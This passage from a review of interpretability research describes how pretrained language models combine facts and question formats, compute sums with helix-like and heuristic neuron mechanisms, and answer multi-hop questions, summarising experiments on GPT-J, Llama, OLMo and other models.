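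The same method gave larger interactions in six pretrained language models. For words such as "walk" that can be nouns or verbs, the interaction's share was 10% to 24% in the deepest layer, after averaging out the context. For nouns used as subjects or objects, it was 5% to 9%. Both shares were close to zero at the input and grew over the layers. The share in the small networks was only 0.6%, but those networks had one hidden layer, so a deep model might build up more interaction from additive input.

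### The same fact in different question formats

If a model combines a component for "capital of" with one for France, we would expect it to reuse both however we ask for France's capital. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this with 230 facts from five relations. They asked about each fact in up to six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements, with ten wordings for each format. They call these formats "tasks", and the interaction they study is between a fact and a question format, not between a relation and an entity.

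They used the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, and split it into parts:

log-probability = average + fact + format + interaction + wording

The table gives each part's share of the variance at different stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B:

| Stage of training | Format | Fact | Interaction | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 84% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
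| End of the main pretraining stage | 60% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| After long-context training | 12% | 22% | 18% | 48% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 32% | 21% | 46% |
| Final model | 3% | 35% | 23% | 39% |

In the three models from after pretraining, the interaction accounts for 21% to 23% of the variance. At first the model is mainly better at some formats than others. By the end, the format hardly matters on average, but it affects which facts the model can answer.

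The test rejects additivity at every stage, but only for the log-probabilities. In the Paris example, the log-probabilities interacted even though the scores added exactly. The adjustment for guessing can also magnify differences. It turns chance-level performance into zero, and the researchers add 10⁻⁷ before taking the logarithm, so a fact that falls to chance in one format gets about −16, while a perfect answer gets 0.

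The design also can't measure the interaction between "capital of" and France, because it treats the two as a single fact and includes any interaction between them in that fact's effect. A model could therefore combine every relation and entity by addition alone and still show a large interaction between fact and format.

To look for separate storage, Elhelo and colleagues searched four models for the attention heads and perceptron units that a model needs to recall a particular fact in a particular format. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected parts reduced accuracy in the target format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. They also replaced the country's name with meaningless letters. Restoring only the selected parts' original activity then recovered 69% to 102% of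 the lost accuracy.

These results show that one can remove a fact from one format while mostly preserving it in others. They are weaker evidence that the model stores the fact several times. The search favored parts specific to one format, so it would tend to miss parts that all formats share. Some of the parts it selected may only help the model retrieve a shared copy of the fact in a particular format. The researchers acknowledge that other parameters may contribute and that they didn't count how many sets of parameters encode each fact.

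In a test of Gemma-2-9B on which countries landmarks are in, removing the selected parts lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The knowledge must still have been accessible by another route. None of these experiments compares the weights for France's capital with those for its language, so they don't show whether models store different relations separately.

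### When person and relation do not add

Changing the relation and the entity in a fully crossed design is easier with invented facts. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave three models lists of four facts in the prompt, for example in this order:

| | eats | carries |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | the apple (1st fact) | the pear (2nd fact) |
| Bob | the plum (3rd fact) | the peach (4th fact) |

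The prompt then asked about one of the facts. Zhou measured how the state at the last token changed when the question switched to another person, to another relation, or to both. Under additivity, the first two changes would sum to the third. Zhou averaged the changes over 16 sets of names and objects, added them to states from new lists, and counted how often the model gave the answer for the other person and the other relation:

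| Vector added to the state | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change of both | 68.5% | 57.1% | 26.0% |
| Sum of the two separate changes | 43.8% | 44.0% | 18.8% |
| None: the model's own state for the target question | 87.9% | 90.7% | 56.7% |

The interaction was 54% as long as the joint change in Qwen, 59% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. These are ratios of lengths, so we can't compare them directly with Elhelo and colleagues' shares of variance. The sum of the separate changes still pointed in nearly the same direction as the joint change, with cosines of 0.86 to 0.89, but it produced considerably fewer correct answers.

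Zhou explains part of the interaction by the order in which the prompt mentions the facts. On this account, a question moves the state to an address for the first, second, third or fourth fact, and the model then reads whatever the prompt says there:

state = context + address of the fact

The names and relations matter only because they determine which fact the question concerns. With addresses a_1 to a_4, the interaction for our list is

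a_4 − a_3 − a_2 + a_1

If the addresses were evenly spaced along a line, such as at 1, 2, 3 and 4, this would be 4 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 0. If they were at 0, 1, 2 and 4, as in an example from Zhou, it would be 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. The real addresses are unevenly spaced. In lists of eight facts, the distance between the last two was 13% to 44% of the distance between the first two.

There is good evidence that the order of the facts matters. Zhou averaged the change in a model's state between a question about one fact and a question about another, then added this average to the state in new lists with different names and objects. Qwen switched to the fact in the intended position in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%, while random vectors almost never worked. A vector from lists about eating, adjusted for length, worked nearly as well on lists about jobs or musical instruments as vectors from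 those lists did.

The addresses belong to facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but the subject of the second fact. For questions about people in Carol's position, the state was closer to the address of the second fact than to the address of the third in 96% to 99% of cases.

Zhou then used the addresses to predict the interaction between person and relation in new lists. The cosine between the predicted and measured interactions was 0.47 in Qwen, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.46 in Llama, compared with −0.02 when Zhou shuffled the order labels. The addresses explain some of the interaction, but much of it must have another source.

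A model that uses a simple additive rule can therefore still show a large interaction, because the rule may depend on a variable other than the ones the experimenter changed. Here that variable is a fact's position in a list. A fact the model learned from many texts, such as France's capital, has no such position, and Merullo and colleagues found that models recall learned facts differently from facts in the prompt. So we can't assume that "capital of" and France interact as strongly as "carries" and Bob.

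## How language models compute sums

Christ and colleagues' network could add using GPT-J's number vectors, but GPT-J itself may add in another way. Other researchers have traced how pretrained models compute sums such as 36 + 59 in a single pass. They largely agree about how models encode each number, but they describe how models combine the two quite differently.

### Digits, periods and the helix

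In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) propose that models encode numbers digit by digit in base 10, with each digit on a circle. They tested Llama 3 8B on comparing pairs of numbers that differed in just one digit. The model was wrong in 8% of cases when the hundreds digits differed, 3% for the tens digits and 6% for the units digits, so it was no more accurate when the numbers were far apart than when they were close. A model that simply placed numbers along a line should compare 347 with 847 more accurately than with 348. When Llama 3 8B added several numbers, its wrong answers tended to differ from the right one in a digit or so, but were not close to it in value.

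In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found periodic features in a version of GPT-2 they had trained further on addition. A feature with period 10 has the same value for 6, 16 and 26, so it encodes the last digit, while a feature with period 2 encodes whether a number is even. These features were critical for the model's addition.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the circles in one formula. They modelled the hidden state for a number n as

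helix(n) = C · (n, cos(360°n/T_1), sin(360°n/T_1), …, cos(360°n/T_k), sin(360°n/T_k))

where T_1 to T_k are the periods and C is a fitted matrix that places these entries in the model's hidden state. With one period, the numbers wind around a circle while moving steadily along a line, which gives a shape like a spring. The full version uses the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so it has nine entries. These are the angles for our sum:

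| Period | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |

In each row, the first two angles add up to the third once we remove any full turns. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 5. The circles with periods 2 and 5 together also give it, because 5 is the only digit that is both odd and a multiple of 5. In principle the circle with period 100 gives the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so the shorter periods help determine the exact number. 95 and 195 fall at the same point on every circle, because 100 is a multiple of every period, so distinguishing them requires the line or some other feature.

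To test whether GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a prompt with a different first number and replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix for the original one. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. They compared the helix with the original state itself and with a version of that state reduced to the nine directions in which the states vary most:

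| Task | Original state | Nine-term helix | Nine strongest directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect. A fit that uses powers of a instead of circles recovers only 37%, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no effect. The helix performs worse on the last three tasks, one of which only requires the model to repeat the number. The state for 36 must therefore contain useful information that the helix leaves out.

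Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the formula only to the numbers 0 to 99. GPT-J's states change abruptly at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

### Turning two helices into one

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in four stages:

1. The hidden states at the two numbers encode them as helices.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
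3. The perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum.
4. The perceptrons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

This method is called the Clock algorithm because adding on a circle is like turning the hand of a clock. The name comes from a method that earlier researchers had found in small transformers trained on modular addition.

The third stage is the hard one. On the line, adding the two vectors is enough, since 36 + 59 is 95. On a circle it isn't. With period 10, the positions of 36 and 59 are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.81, −0.59), which add up to (0, −1.18). This vector points to 270 degrees, halfway between 216 and 324, but the position of 95 is at 180 degrees. Adding the vectors averages the two angles when we need their total. One way to get the total is to multiply coordinates, as in the rotation of single digits:

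cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For our sum this gives −0.81 × 0.81 − 0.59 × 0.59 = −1, which is the first coordinate of 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models don't rely on the line, where addition is much simpler, because it is too noisy. In preliminary tests, they found that GPT-J would be considerably less accurate if it added that way.

There is good evidence that the helix for the sum exists. At some layers, nine numbers describing helix(a + b) capture more of what matters in the last token's state than its 27 strongest directions do. GPT-J can complete 80% of the prompts correctly with about 1% of its neurons (the units inside a perceptron). Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each of these 4,587 neurons as a sum of linear and cosine functions of a, b and a + b. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, GPT-J kept about 75% of that performance.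 In layers 14 to 18 the inputs depend mostly on a and b separately, and from layer 19 mostly on a + b.

They could not isolate the step between stage 3's input and output. They expect GPT-J to use a trigonometric identity like the one above, but acknowledge that other methods would produce the same helix. For instance, some small transformers trained on modular addition start from the averaged angle and then double it. So the Clock account describes the input and output of stage 3 much better than the computation between them.

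### Neurons that respond to patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at what the neurons respond to and reached a different conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, mainly the 8B model, on prompts for each of the four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =".

The researchers first used activation patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the multilayer perceptrons in the middle and late layers do most of the remaining computation. When they replaced the activity of every other component with its average, these components accounted for 96% of the model's performance. A linear probe could find the answer only at the last token, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

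Within those perceptrons, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough. Many of them respond to recognisable patterns. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when an operand is in a certain range, or when both operands are odd. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer. Neurons that respond to only one operand often pass information to later layers instead of raising the scores of answers directly.

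Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither an algorithm nor memorisation. They assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of pattern. However, they had chosen the types by looking at the neurons' activity, and they counted a match when the prompts that activate a neuron and the prompts that fit the pattern overlapped by more than 60%. The labels therefore describe much of what the neurons do, but other descriptions could also fit.

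Which neurons matter also depends on the operation. For example, about 45% of the neurons important for addition are not important for subtraction, multiplication or division. A model that computed "a minus b" by reversing b on each circle and then adding could use more of the same neurons for addition and subtraction.

### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mixture of patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but groups them into two parallel paths. The company's researchers traced features, units that a second network learns from the model's activity and that tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. One path estimates the size of the sum, and the other finds its last digit.

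For 36 + 59, the last-digit path contains a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It raises the scores of all answers that end in 5, such as 15, 45 and 95. The feature works like an entry in a table of digit pairs. A table of 100 such entries covers the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

The size path works with approximate values. Suppose it represents 36 as "somewhere in the thirties" and 59 as "nearly 60", and estimates their sum as about 92. It would then raise the scores of numbers near 92, say from 88 to 97. Only 95 in that range ends in 5, so both paths raise its score and it ends up with the highest. Similarly, attention heads for "France" and heads for "capital of" both raise the score of "Paris".

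To add 36 and 59 on paper, we add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and then add 3 + 5 + 1. The two-path method has no separate carry. Once the model has the last digit, 5, it chooses between 85 and 95 by taking the one closer to its estimate, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct sum. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 than to 95, and the answer would be wrong by ten. This would be the kind of mistake that Levy and Geva observed, with one wrong digit and a large error in value.

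*The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines where models make mistakes when they add several numbers and write the total one digit at a time, from left to right. Each digit is the sum of the digits in its column plus the carry, modulo 10, so the model has to anticipate carries from columns it has not yet written. In a two-dimensional map, the hidden states cluster around the ten digits, and errors are common between clusters. We would expect this if most mistakes happened when two digits were nearly tied, for example because a carry was uncertain.

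### A decimal adder for months and hours

None of these accounts fully identifies the operation that combines the two numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using questions that don't look like sums, such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B converts August to 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate August by six steps, even though it places the months on a circle of twelve.

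The researchers looked for small sets of directions in the last token's state that carry only the month or only the number of months to add. They could then change one without changing the other. For example, they transferred October from "six months after October" into "two months after April", and the model answered December. These swaps succeeded in over 95% of cases just before the perceptron in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for months fell by about 80 points, and the researchers could control the result instead. The two inputs therefore seem to combine in that perceptron. Plain sums, weekdays and hours showed a similar pattern.

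Next, they copied the result from one type of prompt into another:

- With the result of "6 + 8 =" inserted into a question about months, the model answered February, about as reliably as it answers such questions normally.
- With the result for "six months after August" inserted into an ordinary sum, it answered 14. Over 60% of such transfers gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, and none gave a month.
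- Questions with the answer September gave either 9 or 21, depending on whether the count had passed December.

We would expect the extra 100 from the helix, since 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent the hundreds digit at all here, because sums of months never need it.

The transfers also show why the model fails on some harder questions. For example, it gives the wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October. On such questions, the number that appeared after a transfer was still the correct sum in 63% of attempts. For October, which is month 10, that sum is 30. The model can therefore add the numbers but often fails to convert the sum into the right month, in this case June.

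In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the adding. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group adds the numbers on its own circle. The two neurons with period 2 distinguish odd from even results. Removing only those two shifts probability from the right answer to adjacent numbers, for example from 22 to 21 and 23.

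Llama's perceptrons also have a suitable way to multiply. Each neuron takes two readings of the hidden state h and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here g and u are the neuron's two input vectors, and SiLU is a smooth version of max(x, 0). In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor responds to the starting month, day or hour and the other to the number being added. One such neuron is active when the hour is a multiple of 5 and the number to add is 1, 6, 11 or 16. This would let the model compute products like those in the formula for cos(x + y), but Feucht and colleagues only hypothesize that the neurons serve this purpose. In plain sums, both factors respond to both numbers, so their separate roles are less clear.

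They also fitted probes for the circles using ordinary addition problems, then used the probes to change the encoded sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed as intended, which is strong evidence that the circles matter outside plain arithmetic. But they had to make the circles ten times their usual size, so these features alone may not determine the answer. They tested only Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-J's perceptrons lack this built-in multiplication.

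### The component that depends on both inputs

Another way to study the combining step is to subtract everything that depends on each input separately and test whether the remainder is enough to produce the answer. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, using prompts that give the start and end dates of a conference, such as 13 January and 13 March, and then the start of a second period of the same length, such as 13 May. The model has to supply the month in which the second period ends, which is July in this example. If the three months are A, B and C, the model must work out the gap B − A, which the prompt never states, and add it to C.

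They ran the model on all combinations of months and split the last token's state at each layer into eight parts:

state = mean + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC

The part h_A is the average effect of the first month, h_AB is the interaction between the first two, and h_ABC is whatever depends on all three and isn't in the other parts.

In Llama-3.1-8B, h_AB follows the gap B − A in the middle layers. The model normally ranks the right month among its top three answers for 85% of prompts. Removing h_AB around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced that share, while keeping only h_AB and the mean preserved it. From layer 18, the same was true of h_ABC, which by then follows the answer. The model thus performs a subtraction and then an addition in successive layers of a single pass.

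The researchers also shifted h_AB to correspond to a longer gap, and the model's answer moved accordingly. A part taken from prompts about hours also worked in prompts about months, so the model seems to represent "two steps later" similarly in both. The researchers report the same progression in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

The joint effects of B with C and of C with A also follow the differences between those months, but removing them barely changed the model's answers. Control experiments suggest that such patterns can arise just because two months appear in the same text. A probe would easily detect the difference between C and B, even though the model doesn't use it for this task.

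From layer 18 on, the model did better with only the mean and h_ABC than with its complete state. Arora and colleagues suspect that the other parts of the state interfere with the answer in the last few layers.

The answer has to be entirely in the interaction because the months form a circle. For any two months A and B, the answer runs through all twelve months as C does. The average of the answer over C is therefore the same for every choice of A and B, however the model encodes it, so h_A, h_B and h_AB cannot contain the answer. Arora and colleagues' result therefore shows when the joint effect appears and that the model uses it, but not whether a simple rule produces it.

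### Is arithmetic a kind of retrieval?

Adding numbers by looking up digit pairs in a table seems more like memory than calculation. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, found a resemblance between memory and calculation in the weights of OLMo-2-7B.

Their method relies on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a small change to the weights in some direction raises the loss steeply, the loss is highly curved in that direction. Directions that many texts rely on have high curvature on average. A direction that matters only for one memorised passage may be highly curved for that passage but has little effect on others, so it looks flat when averaged over about 20 million tokens. The researchers removed the flattest directions from the perceptrons in layers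 23 to 25. These are some of the scores before and after:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Factual questions (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Science questions with a relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
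| True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Logical deduction with seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| Recognising formal fallacies | 54.0% | 52.0% |

The edit impaired arithmetic at least as much as factual recall, but left logical reasoning mostly intact. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, including "20 + 80 + 160", but then gave 220 where the original gave 260.

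The effect on facts varied widely. On Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, accuracy on company CEOs fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. A linear decoder had matched GPT-J in 6% of cases for company CEOs and 92% for largest cities. Merullo and colleagues attribute the difference to how often such facts appear in training. Rare facts may need their own directions, while common ones may share directions with much other text.

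This doesn't show that the model had memorised its sums. The edit removes directions that few texts use, and the researchers acknowledge that these could include precise mechanisms for arithmetic. They also tested an older method for removing memorised text, which cut exact recitation of the training passages to 6% but lowered accuracy on multi-step arithmetic only from 29.2% to 27.2%. The comparison is imperfect because that method was much less effective on memorised quotations it hadn't been trained to remove, but it shows that a model can lose most of a set of memorised passages and keep nearly all of this arithmetic.

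The location of the edit may matter too. OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 32 layers, and Llama combines the two numbers in layer 18. If OLMo adds at a similar depth, the edit to layers 23 to 25 may have left the addition intact and damaged the step that turns the result into a word. An experimenter could check this by transferring the edited model's intermediate sums, as Feucht and colleagues did with months.

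The tests of logic are also easier to pass with an imprecise model, because an expression is either true or false, while a sum has one right answer among hundreds of numbers. Guessing would get about half of the expressions and half of the fallacies right, so a model that scores 54% on fallacies has little ability to lose. Merullo and colleagues give the expression "False or not (True) and False" as an example of improved logic. The original and edited models both group it incorrectly and wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The original model also changes the remaining "and" to an "or" and answers true. The edited model keeps the "and" and reaches the right answer, false, despite the two earlier mistakes.

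These results are a reason not to treat arithmetic and logic as one category. In this model, arithmetic shares a weakness with factual recall that most of the logical tasks lack. But the model wrote out its steps in the logic examples, so the comparison doesn't show how well it could draw the same conclusions in a single pass.

A language model can use both retrieval and computation to add. Llama uses the same neurons for 6 + 8 and for six months after August, which storing every sum separately would not explain. The model can retrieve a stored response to "ends in 6, ends in 9" and use it in sums that were not in its training data.

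### Which parts factor

Language models represent the two numbers in a sum largely separately, and in this respect their arithmetic is at least as compositional as their recall of geographical facts. GPT-J represents 36 with the same helix whichever number it has to add. Feucht and colleagues could move the representation of October into another question without moving the other operand, much as Agarwal moved "language of" from Japan to France.

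The way a model combines the codes for two numbers can't be split into a separate contribution from each, except when the codes are positions on a line. Every account includes units that respond to both numbers at once, whether they are neurons for a range of results, features for a pair of digits, or products of two readings. This rules out simply adding the two codes, but not combining them by another fixed rule, such as rotation. The 28 neurons in Llama are the best evidence that a pretrained model reuses something like such a rule.

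The heuristic and Clock accounts are more compatible than they seem. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that is most active when a sum ends in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe its activity as a cosine with period 10. The neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 could belong to Anthropic's size path. A table with enough digit pairs also produces the same last digits as a rotation. Feucht and colleagues' count of 28 neurons is far below the thousands in other accounts, but they counted only one layer and left the others in place.

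The two accounts differ on whether one rule organises all these neurons. A model that adds by rotation should be equally accurate on every pair of numbers, while one that uses a collection of patterns may fail on some. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all do worse when the numbers are large, which fits the pattern account somewhat better, though noise or a lack of large sums in the training text could have the same effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods that work together. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama than in GPT-J.

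The two studies from 2026 also partly disagree. Both find that the inputs combine at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues found totals there that still distinguish 9 from 21, although both give the same month, and could not reliably detect a circle of months for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. In Arora and colleagues' prompts, the joint component already tracks the month itself at layer 18. The model has to infer the gap from these prompts, so it may compute the answer differently. Alternatively, their measure may pick up decimal totals in the many cases where the count doesn't pass December.

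How models add larger numbers is another open problem. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B gets about 99% of sums right for numbers up to 999 with totals between 200 and 999. Circles with periods up to 100 cannot determine the hundreds digit of those totals. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed neurons with longer periods, because keeping only the 28 neurons they identified reduced accuracy mostly when both numbers were large.

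## Answering questions that join several facts

To name the capital of the country where Mount Rainier National Park lies, a model has to identify the country as the United States and then recall its capital. Researchers call each fact a hop, and the entity that links the two facts, here the United States, the bridge entity. Models often state both facts correctly when asked about them separately but still get the two-hop question wrong. This happens even in geography, which supplies some of the relations that linear decoders fit best.

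Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, counted such failures in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions about real entities that join two, three or four facts. Among the questions for which a model got every single fact right, it failed on the whole question this often:

| Facts joined | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% (298 of 531) | 41% (420 of 1,029) |
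| 3 | 73% (366 of 499) | 59% (477 of 807) |
| 4 | 81% (178 of 220) | 59% (397 of 672) |

Many other errors occur because the model lacks at least one of the facts needed. GPT-J got 860 two-hop questions wrong, and for 562 of them it also got at least one of the single facts wrong. Llama got 721 two-hop questions wrong, including 301 where it also got at least one of the single facts wrong.

### From the park to the capital

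Consider the prompt "The capital of the country where Mount Rainier National Park lies is". If a model answers it in a single pass by way of the United States, it has to do roughly the following:

1. The early layers put together the tokens of the park's name and add facts about the park to its hidden state, including its country.
2. Somewhere in the prompt, a hidden state comes to represent the United States as an entity.
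3. Layers that hold facts about countries add "Washington" to that state.
4. Attention heads copy "Washington" to the last token, and the output head turns it into the answer.

This can go wrong in at least three ways:

- A storage failure means that the model lacks one of the facts, or gives it only for some wordings of the question.
- A timing failure means that "United States" appears only after the layers that could have added "Washington".
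- A reuse failure means that "United States" appears in time, but in a form from which the remaining layers cannot retrieve the capital.

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Eden Biran and colleagues found that models resolve the two hops in different layers and at different token positions. They argued that the bridge entity sometimes appears too late for the second hop. To address this, they used back-patching, which saves a hidden state from a later layer in one run and inserts it into an earlier layer in a second run. The bridge entity, here "United States", can then pass through the layers it had missed. Back-patching corrected some of the wrong answers.

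Timing failures are plausible. Hochman and colleagues found that for most single facts, a model needs no further processing of the entity after the early to middle layers, so a country that appears only in layer 20 comes too late for most of that processing.

Work on editing a model's facts also supports this account. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) studied a technique that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one layer. The edit worked best in an early layer when a question used the new fact as its first hop, and in a late layer when the question used it as the second. No single layer suits both uses, and writing the same fact into several layers almost doubled accuracy on two-hop questions, a gain of 15.5 percentage points.

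### Pictures as a first hop

A model that answers questions about photographs has a similar problem. It must recognise the Perito Moreno Glacier in a picture before it can recall that the glacier is in Argentina. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 such vision-language models with text-only versions, which received the entity's name instead of the picture. The comparison excluded every question on which the vision model misidentified the entity, but 11 of the 14 still recalled facts less accurately from pictures than their text-only versions did from names. For example, LLaVA-MORE-8B answered 23% of its questions correctly, while the Llama model it is built on answered 41% correctly.

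The researchers then trained linear probes to identify the pictured object after each layer. As a timing account predicts, the probes did poorly until the middle to late layers in three LLaVA models with large losses, but did well from the early layers on in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had lost little or nothing.

To test this, the team took questions that the text model got right and the LLaVA model got wrong. They copied the outputs of the text model's early perceptrons at the entity's name into the LLaVA model, at the position where they estimated the outputs would help most. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% for copying to random positions and 13% for back-patching.

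Supplying the missing early processing helped, but most of the loss remained, and back-patching did no better than the random control. That control is demanding because it also brings in the text model's knowledge of the entity. Writing out the reasoning, which lets a model process the entity's name from the first layer, worked well for some models. Pixtral-Large, with 124 billion parameters, improved from 56% to 71%, nearly closing its gap to the text model.

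### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model works through the hops in order, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer does. Liu and colleagues checked this with Patchscopes, a technique that inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model describe what the state represents. They used only questions the model had answered correctly.

For two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as expected. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at the subject's last token in layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the end of the prompt in layer 10.1. With four facts, the order reversed. The answer became readable in layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity in layer 5.6. The order did not reverse in GPT-J, where the averages for four facts were layer 5.4 for the first bridge entity and layer 9.5 for the answer.

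Liu and colleagues hypothesize that models also recall likely answers directly from the words of the question, without first working out each bridge entity. Corrupting the early-layer states of the last few tokens harmed GPT-J's correct answers more than corrupting the subject's states did. In Llama, the subject's states mattered much more. A model could make an early guess without combining any facts, since a question that ends by asking for a language or a continent already narrows the options. These results make it harder to treat every correct answer to a long question as evidence of step-by-step retrieval.

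Lateness may also depend on how the model learned the facts. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that the bridge entity is late because of fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model on additional text. It cites earlier evidence that two-hop failures are milder when the model learned one of the two facts in its original training. We therefore can't assume that timing failures are equally common for facts such as France's capital, which models learn in their original training.

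### Eighteen tasks with two steps

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, asked whether models that give the right answer actually go through the intermediate one. They wrote each task as y = g(f(x)), where f is the first step and g the second. Their 18 tasks cover facts, word meanings, arithmetic, spelling and colours. These are five of them:

| First step | Second step | Example |
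|---|---|---|
| Park → country | Country → capital | Mount Rainier National Park → United States → Washington, D.C. |
| Film → director | Director → birth year | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
| Word → opposite | English → Spanish | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Add 100 | Double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 |
| Drop the last letter | Reverse | responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser |

Each prompt gave ten inputs with their final answers, then a new input. It didn't state the task, so the model had to infer from pairs such as "Cape Fear" and "1942" that it should give the director's birth year. Khandelwal and Pavlick chose this format to avoid pushing the model towards the intermediate step.

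The compositionality gap, a term from Press and colleagues, is the share of examples with a wrong final answer among those for which the model gets each step right on its own. In a later study, the gap for Llama 3 3B ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. The proportion of examples in which the model could do every step did not correlate with the proportion in which it could do the whole task.

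On four of the tasks (parks, books and their authors' birth years, opposites in Spanish, and adding 100 before doubling), they compared more models:

| Smaller or non-reasoning model | Gap | Larger or reasoning model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 72% | Llama 3 405B | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 74% | OLMo 2 32B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini | 18% |

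Larger models did better, but the gains shrank with size, and Llama's gap didn't shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters. The last two rows compare models that answer directly with reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. All of these models are now well behind the best current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current systems do.

Some of the gap arises because the prompt gives examples without explaining the task. When the prompt began with an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. A model that fails on the park task may therefore have stored both facts and be able to combine them, but misidentify the task from the examples.

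### Through the intermediate answer or past it

Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the output head after every layer, as Merullo and colleagues had done for capitals, to see whether the intermediate answer appeared on the way. They scored the intermediate answer by its best reciprocal rank in any layer, which is 1 if that answer ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/10 if it ranks tenth. For tasks that can also be done in the other order, such as doubling first and then adding 200, they counted either intermediate result.

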